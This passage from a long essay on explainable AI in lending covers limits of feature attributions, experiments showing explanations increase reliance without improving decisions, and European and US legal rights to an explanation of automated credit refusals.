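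Suppose a reader has some rule for turning utilisation's share into a verdict, "rising" or "falling". Let a be the probability that the rule is right for the rising model it handles worst, and b the same for the falling model it handles worst. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and someone who always answers "rising" also gets 1 + 0 = 1. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule using only the attribution can guarantee a total above 1.

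Two invented models show how the proof works. Both depend only on utilisation, and their log-odds are linear between the values in the table.

| Utilisation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.4 |

An applicant with 50 per cent utilisation has log-odds of 0 in both models, and the reference case, with 0 per cent, has log-odds of −1.0. By completeness, utilisation therefore has a share of 1.0 in both. If the applicant reduces her utilisation to 40 per cent, her log-odds fall by 0.2 in model A but rise by 0.4 in model B. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether reducing her utilisation would lower or raise her log-odds.

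The general proof does the same for any pair of behaviours. It keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it farther away until the average over the reference cases gives the desired share. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may ignore all but one feature, which then gets the same share as in a one-feature model.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's guarantee is about the worst model in a large class, so it does not show that attributions mislead readers about half of the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to rare cases. For a simple family of curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they prove that the share has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 per cent of the models in the setting they analyse.

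They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature and whether small changes in it mattered much. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which focus on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method was near random guessing.

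None of these models was a boosted tree, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to boosted trees, because their outputs change in steps instead of along sloping lines. But the counterexample also works with steps. Model A could output −1 below 20 per cent utilisation, −0.2 from 20 to 45, 0 from 45 to 55 and 0.2 above that, and model B could be the same with −0.2 and 0.2 exchanged. The applicant at 50 per cent again gets a share of 1.0 from both, and either model can be built with a few splits.

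A lender can avoid this problem by restricting the class of models. Boosting software can prevent the estimated risk from falling as utilisation rises, which rules out model B. The applicant then knows from the restriction, not from the attribution, that lowering her utilisation can't raise her estimated risk. The theorem also doesn't rule out using a share as it is defined, as a part of the gap between her estimate and the reference.

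### Asking the model directly

Based on their result, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model. If the applicant wants to know how 40 per cent utilisation would affect the model's prediction, the lender can enter that figure in her record and run the model again.

They prove that this works for questions about small changes when there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the ten pixels of a watermark affect an image model's output. If the limit is 1, about 20,000 queries will detect an effect of more than 1 per cent from a 5 per cent change in the pixels at least 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

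A boosted model has no such limit, because its output can jump at a threshold, and random queries may miss a narrow step. Someone who can read the trees can instead query every interval between thresholds. If the trees split on utilisation at 200 thresholds, they divide its range into 201 intervals, and the output is constant within each while the rest of the record stays fixed. One query per interval therefore gives the model's exact output for one applicant at every possible level of utilisation. Two such features could have about 40,000 combinations, and for many features the lender would need the solvers that search for counterfactuals. Queries can still describe impossible records, so linked fields such as balance and utilisation have to change together.

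Applicants and outside auditors often can't run these queries. They are also at a disadvantage because, as Krishna and colleagues note, someone can make a discriminatory model produce innocuous explanations.

### Fixing the claim before testing it

Querying works because the question is definite. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests conflict because "accurately represents the model" is too vague. Anyone testing an explanation must first decide what it claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. All eight tests in the analysis, including the four below, fit this scheme.

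| Test | What the explanation claims | Comparisons | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The shares predict the size of each fall in the score | A chosen set of changes to the input | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Features with larger total shares cause larger falls | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced by reference values | Correlation |
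| Comprehensiveness | The prediction depends on the named features | The named features removed | One result |
| Sufficiency | The named features are enough | All other features removed | One result |

Other researchers have concluded from such conflicts that some of these measures are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues disagree that the conflicts show unreliability. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things, so they can conflict without either being wrong. Which one a lender should use depends on the purpose of the explanation, and checking either measure more carefully won't settle it.

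This argument is convincing for tests that compare a model's outputs, but it doesn't address the view that a faithful explanation must also match the model's internal computation. Rudin's example of an explanation that wrongly cites race could pass several output tests. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that explanations could be held to this stricter standard, and they limit their conclusion to tests of behaviour.

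### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

They apply the scheme to a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo published in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the procedure selects those reasons. It first groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history. It then takes the gap in log-odds between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile, and uses single-reference Shapley values to divide that gap among the factors. The refusal notice lists the k factors with the largest shares.

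Shanklin and colleagues show that this choice is equivalent to a faithfulness test. Let N be the factors that a notice names and D a group of factors that the tester replaces with the reference's values. The best notice is the one with the highest

correlation between s(x) − s(x with D replaced) and |N ∩ D| / k

over groups D drawn with weights that come from the Shapley formula. A notice does well if the score falls further when the tester replaces more of its named factors. Since the procedure always picks the notice with the highest correlation, a bank that used this test to audit its own notices would always pass. The test is useful only if the bank can justify the choices inside it.

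They find one choice, that of the reference, justified if the bank sets it close to the standard for approval. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and a reference near the cut-off shows where the applicant fell short. The comparison in the US rules with applicants who narrowly passed also supports this choice. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the published illustration uses a more favourable profile, with each feature at its 75th percentile.

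How to treat interactions remains an open question. In one example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named problems. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

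Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, as with utilisation at the start and end of the month. If an applicant has both problems, correcting one changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, and they leave for later work how the bank chooses a claim and combines results. The bank could merge credit history and utilisation into one factor, which would score the full 4 and come first in the notice. The applicant would then have to find out for herself that fixing either one was enough.

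## What explanations do to the people who use them

A reader can misunderstand or ignore an explanation that accurately describes the model. Researchers study the effects of explanations by giving them to some people and not to others, and the results depend heavily on what they measure.

Suppose a loan officer sees the credit model's estimate for the refused applicant and the Shapley values for that estimate. She may get better at predicting how the model would score other people, which would show that she understands the model. She may make more correct decisions. She may also rely on the model more selectively, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The applicant may become more willing to accept the refusal, even if it was a mistake.

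Self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends checking performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. Its first experiment shows participants the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, because a person who improves after seeing both may have needed only the prediction.

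### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood, most with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, some had one that used eight features, and the rest had no model. Half of the people with each model could see its coefficients, and the other half saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

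For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate on average than the participants.

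The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model estimated its price less accurately than people who had none, and seeing the coefficients made the estimates even worse.

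In a second experiment with 750 people, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York's high prices had confused participants. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients also had the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers suspect that too much detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

The participants were laypeople recruited online, and the evidence about catching mistakes comes from only two apartments, one of them invented. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a readable model automatically makes its users better at finding its errors. The first experiment also shows why questionnaires can mislead. Participants reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but their own estimates were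 equally far from both models' predictions.

### Experts who misread the charts

Even trained data scientists can misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two tools, one for additive models like the EBM and one for Shapley values, and then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much.

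The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they filled in missing ages with the average, 38, which produced a suspicious jump in the plot at that age. One participant noticed that being 38 seemed to raise predicted income the most, could not say why, and accepted it because the plot showed it. The plot had revealed the fault, but the participant treated the jump as a finding about income. In the husky and wolf experiment, by contrast, most students worked out that the classifier was using patches of snow in the photographs, which are easier to recognise as a fault than a jump in a curve.

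### More reliance without better decisions

Many early experiments used an AI system much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often would improve their decisions, even an uninformative explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this by choosing systems about as accurate as people. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI's predictions helped them, and in some cases people working with the AI did better than either alone. Explanations added no further improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

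Reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, a hypothetical loan officer decides 100 cases with advice that is correct in 80 of them.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Follows advice overall | 76 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

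The officer makes 20 mistakes either way, but in the second column more of them are the model's mistakes, which she failed to catch. If the model tends to be wrong about one group of applicants, that group will bear more of the harm. She could also have made 80 correct decisions by following the advice every time, so her review doesn't make the bank's decisions more accurate.

Later work supports much of Bansal's result, including for explanations written by language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When people saw only the prediction, they followed correct advice clearly more often than wrong advice. Explanations narrowed that difference because they increased reliance largely when the AI was wrong. This comparison of correct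 and wrong advice came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation, but it closely fits the earlier pattern.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a loan officer does. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, perhaps because those people were also better at knowing when to overrule it. Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no detectable difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before most of the current language models, so the size of the loss may have changed.

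These averages don't rule out benefits in particular tasks. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerns people judging the effectiveness of tutors' feedback, describes earlier findings as mixed and cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was unreliable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support. Until someone has tested an explanation on a given task, it is reasonable to assume that it won't improve decisions there.

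### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might do better than online volunteers, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by asking 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model or from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

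| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, the heat maps highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so a clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and adding the heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and might be more careful with patients on a ward.

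A smaller trial from 2025 suggests that general training in AI isn't enough either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such training and gave them a set of cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice had none. Because every participant received written advice, the trial measures the harm from bad advice and not the added effect of an explanation.

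### Why wrong advice becomes more convincing

Most explanations give only the reasons for the model's answer. If the credit model refuses an applicant because of high credit utilisation, the explanation will include her utilisation but not the reasons to doubt the refusal, such as a clerical error in the figure or a recent inheritance large enough to clear her debts. The loan officer has to think of those objections unaided.

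Shapley values also describe only the model's estimate, so the refused applicant's shares would be the same whether she was going to repay or default. An officer who doesn't know this may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the model has considered the case carefully.

Checking also takes effort, and people may skip it if they expect the AI to be right. But haste can't be the whole reason, because people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* took much longer to respond when shown the most persuasive explanations. They may have spent the extra time reading the argument rather than testing it.

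According to earlier research reviewed in *AI Knows Best?*, people who know less about a task are more likely to rely on wrong advice. Misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text do, and wrong explanations in both forms together can be doubly misleading. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and the text disagreed, so a lender that edited out such disagreements to make its letters read smoothly would remove a useful warning.

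### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer first. In the third of their apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate all 12 prices before they learned that a model existed. They then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

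Someone who first said $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million would have a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simple transparent model and the complex opaque one, so transparency again did not make people follow the model more. But people who could see the coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the first two experiments. They had already studied the apartment, so they may have been more likely to notice that it had too many bathrooms. The experiment also changed other things, such as the length of the training, so making their own estimate first may not explain all of the improvement.

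The fourth experiment tested a simpler remedy. Some participants saw a note saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared. A lender could automatically add similar notes for applicants who differ greatly from those in the model's training data. The notes would not help with ordinary-looking applications that the model gets wrong.

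Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Loan officers who dislike such a system and have hundreds of files to clear might type in a token first answer.

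### Arguments on both sides and answers people can check

Another approach is for software to give the evidence for and against each option and let the person choose, without recommending an answer. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023. Thao Le and colleagues tested a version of it on house prices in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using weights of evidence to decide which facts supported or opposed each price range. Compared with participants who received a recommendation and an explanation, those who received only the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

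For a refused applicant, such a display might list the missed payment and high utilisation on one side and ten years in the same job on the other. It takes longer to read than a recommendation, and someone still has to decide how much each item should count.

Explanations can also help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, highlighting the AI's route let people quickly see whether it ran through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. When the maze was easy, the highlighted route made little difference because people could already check the answer themselves. Paying more for correct answers also changed how carefully people checked.

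Loan officers have few ways to verify a model's recommendation. They can check a claim that an applicant missed a payment in March against the bank's records, and may find a clerical error. But nobody can check on the day of the decision whether she will default next year. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because most don't let the reader verify the recommendation. A lender can at least give reasons that cite facts the officer and the applicant can look up.

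### Accepting a bad outcome

When researchers study people affected by a decision, they often measure acceptance instead of accuracy. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from University College Dublin's Smurfit business school, reports an experiment with 859 UK adults. Participants imagined losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. They all answered on seven-point scales.

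| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The effects are large, but even with explanations, emotional trust stayed below the midpoint of 4 and the intention to appeal stayed above it.

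The research appears to have started as a workshop paper, *Explanation Matters*, which Trinity College Dublin's page *Professor Brian Barry* lists among the law professor's 2025 publications. Its title refers to procedural justice, the idea that people judge a decision partly by whether they think the process was fair. In the experiment, participants' feeling that the court had shown respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. These statistical estimates would overstate the effect of respect on trust if participants who already trusted the process more also rated it as more respectful.

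On the favourable reading, explanations work because the court treats the losing party as someone owed a reason. Two earlier experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, partly support this. People saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge, and the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave more interpretable decisions. But their views of fairness seemed to depend most on whether they believed the decision was accurate and the case thoroughly considered, and an explanation can create those beliefs without making the decision more accurate.

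The other reading is that explanations pacify people who have good reason to object. Imagine that 100 people lose their cases and that 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of the 20 who were wrongly ruled against. If an explanation calms everyone equally and the number of appeals falls to 45, only 9 of the 20 wrong rulings are appealed. If the explanation helps people see whether they have a case, the total might also fall to 45 while the number of appeals against wrong rulings rises to 15. Average scores for trust and intention to appeal can't distinguish these two results. An experiment would have to vary whether the ruling was wrong and whether the explanation gave people a way to notice the error.

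### Empty explanations

Explanations may well pacify people, because people sometimes respond to an explanation that contains no information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, and 94 per cent if she said she was in a hurry. When she said that she had to make copies, which was true of everyone in the queue, 93 per cent agreed. With 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave no reason or said she had to make copies, and 42 per cent agreed when she said she was in a hurry.

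Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Participants used a nutrition app that gave no explanation, a real one or an empty one, and they trusted it about as much with the empty explanation as with the real one. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference. The photocopier result also suggests that empty reasons may lose their effect when more is at stake, as in a court case or a loan application.

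The Dublin experiment also provides slight evidence the other way, since describing how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining how it reached the recommendation. A general description of the software may rightly reassure someone about the process, but it does little to help a losing party find a mistake in their own case.

Explanations do not always increase acceptance. Esch et al. (2025) asked 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources, and varied both the outcome and the amount of information about the system. A favourable outcome was the best predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance, and the results were evidence against a general effect of transparency. Everyone in the Dublin experiment lost, so it could not compare the effect of an explanation with the effect of winning. A 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Zahra Atf and Peter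 Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, which is consistent with both results.

People may also react differently to real losses than to imagined ones. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. A lender could collect better evidence than a survey by randomly sending refused applicants one of two truthful letters, one with general reasons and one with the facts they would need to spot an error, and having staff recheck every file. If the second letter led to more challenges from people the lender had wrongly refused, it would be the better explanation, even if it reduced applicants' trust in the lender.

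## What is owed to people affected by automated decisions

What a refused applicant loses without an explanation is a better test of whether the lender owes her one than how explanations affect trust. Their effect on trust can't settle the question, because explanations can calm people who have good reason to object.

### Why a lender might owe an explanation

A loan applicant who isn't told why she was rejected may lose the chance to correct a mistake. If her credit file wrongly shows a missed payment, she is probably the only person who would recognize the error and want to fix it. But she has no reason to look for it unless the lender tells her that a missed payment counted against her.

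Even if the lender has every fact right, she may want to contest the decision. Perhaps she missed the payment because her bank had frozen her account after a fraud, and she thinks a sensible lender would overlook the missed payment. Or she may accept the refusal and want to improve her chances before she applies again, for example by paying down her cards. In both cases she needs to know something about the rule the lender applied.

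In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent and advance their own interests within institutions that have power over them. She argues that people need to know how an institution's rules led to the decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. Her argument is strongest where people can't easily leave. A borrower can try another lender, but the credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on almost every adult in Germany, so the next lender may see the same bad score.

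The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas draw a similar distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A rule can be easy to describe and still make no sense to the person it affects. "You lose points for moving house" is clear, but it doesn't show whether the rule is fair. Feature attributions don't show how the developers built the model, including which data they used and what they chose to predict, and Selbst and Barocas argue that judging a rule requires this information.

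They also discuss an argument for explaining decisions that doesn't depend on what the applicant does with the explanation. Many people feel that an institution that judges them without giving reasons fails to respect them. A German court held in 2025 that people can claim damages if opaque scoring leaves them feeling powerless. This argument is hard to turn into a precise duty, because an empty but courteous letter may feel as respectful as an informative one. It does at least rule out made-up reasons, since a lender that deceives an applicant isn't treating her as someone who is owed reasons.

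### The case against a right to explanation

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The objection has some force against publishing a whole model, but much less against giving one person the reasons for one refusal. A letter that mentions a 50 per cent limit on utilisation reveals one threshold. A competitor would need a great many such letters to reconstruct a model with thousands of trees.

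Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, and if she pays off debt to meet a target, the lender benefits too. The problem is with features such as credit utilisation, which she can also lower by getting a higher credit limit, without reducing her debt. Secrecy is a poor solution, because people who can afford professional advice will learn how to do this anyway. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where a precise explanation could teach a criminal how to avoid detection next time.

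Explanations also cost money. A program can fill in letters cheaply, but people have to answer the challenges. If a lender refuses 1,500 of 10,000 applicants and one in ten of those refused asks for a half-hour review, the reviews take 75 hours of staff time. Lenders can afford that for most loans, but it could be excessive for very small purchases. Vredenburgh considers the cost of a right to explanation tolerable.

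The most serious objection is that explanations protect people badly. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation leaves individuals to police systems they have little time or expertise to challenge. Krishnan's argument for direct fairness checks supports this objection, since comparing outcomes across thousands of cases can reveal discrimination that no single letter would. Every woman's letter may describe a lender's model correctly even if the lender refuses women twice as often as equally reliable men.

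But an audit can miss errors that an explanation would expose. In the credit model, 2,000 of every 10,000 applicants have high utilisation and no missed payment, and the lender approves them. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly records a missed payment for 1 per cent of them. The lender then wrongly refuses 20 people, and its overall refusal rate rises from 15.0 to 15.2 per cent. Unless the errors fall mostly on one group, an auditor would see nothing unusual. If the refusal letter mentioned the missed payment, each of the 20 could spot the error at once. Audits therefore add a lot to explanations but are a poor substitute for them.

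### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to provide this information. The bureau went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given some of her social and demographic data equal weight, and it told her nothing further after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing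 the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough.

CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the bureau should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the bureau's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received indicated a very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

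In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them, covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The court reasoned that people can't use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR contains a right to have an individual decision explained. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it didn't, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding on its own.

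### What counts as meaningful information

The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the calculation. A convincing account of a different procedure would not meet this requirement of faithfulness. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

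Under the Court's ruling, sending an applicant all 6,765 trees doesn't count as transparency, and a lender can't refuse to explain its decision because the model has that many.

The Court of Justice suggested that, for credit profiles, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion and adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

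A counterfactual explanation would fit that description, but one that mentioned only the refused applicant's missed payment would leave out the change she could actually make. The Court's wording allows national courts to ask for more than one variation, and they should do so in cases like hers.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't exclude access in advance whenever it would compromise a trade secret, as Austrian law generally did. This procedure also helps with verification, because CK could not test whether an explanation matched the bureau's calculation, whereas an authority can demand the records and check.

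### SCHUFA before the Federal Court of Justice

CK's right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, in an earlier case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on that score to decide whether to sign a contract. In such cases, a credit bureau can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only calculates the score and that the bank decides.

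Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to apply this rule in the four SCHUFA cases that it sent back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of repayment, and referred them to its website for more. In 2025 the Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to reveal more, including the weights of the most important criteria.

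The federal judges set those rulings aside because the Dresden court had not established whether any company had relied on the scores in a decision that harmed the four. But they made this much easier to prove. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a consumer only has to show that SCHUFA passed on a score and that a refusal came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, so the consumer doesn't have to prove how a bank reached its decision, though SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption.

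SCHUFA welcomed the ruling, but the judges found that its 2023 letters would not have been good enough if the claimants had a right to an explanation. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must now decide how far that right extends, so the ruling doesn't settle whether SCHUFA has to reveal the weights.

Requiring a refusal before an explanation is owed makes sense if the explanation is for contesting a decision, but it is bad for correcting errors and for planning. dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyer, Axel Rinkler, argued at the hearing that an explanation lets people fix mistakes before a bank turns them down. Under the court's reading of the GDPR, someone who suspects an error may have to wait until it harms them to get an explanation.

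A new section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which applies from 20 November 2026, is meant to close that gap. According to Reuters, it requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person has been turned down. The courts may have to decide whether SCHUFA's new scorecard, which lets people add up their own points, satisfies this requirement.

An explanation also does little good if nobody acts on the affected person's reply. One consumer told vzbv that SCHUFA had the wrong length of residence for his address. The bureau offered to correct it only if he supplied an official certificate at his own expense, and didn't tell him where the wrong information had come from.

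### New credit rules and the AI Act

EU consumer-credit law now contains a right that reaches further than the GDPR in one important respect. Under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the right applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee approves each result.

The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her so without delay, along with whether it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. Countries must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's summary.

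Germany's version, published in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), includes a standard information form. The form tells borrowers that if a lender refuses them because of a database search, the lender must give them the result promptly and free of charge. The borrower can then check the result for errors and has a document linking the refusal to the bureau. The form must also disclose when automated decision-making has personalised the price, which matters to people who get a loan but pay more for it.

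The directive also requires lenders to consider relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, and may not base the assessment on credit history alone. The credit model in the worked example uses only missed payments and utilisation, so a lender in the EU could not lawfully rely on it alone, however well the lender explained the results.

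Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A refused borrower can't safely count on Article 86 before then. Even afterwards, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it may add more for people refused a job than for people refused a loan.

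These rights also apply beyond lending. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain why it had shut some drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their review was more than symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority published a draft on explaining automated decisions in April 2026. The authority's €825 million fine against Uber is under appeal, so that case is not yet a reliable guide to what companies must do.

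### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, hoping it would discourage discrimination, teach people how to improve their credit and let them correct misinformation. The duty applies to any refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision, so an American applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive.

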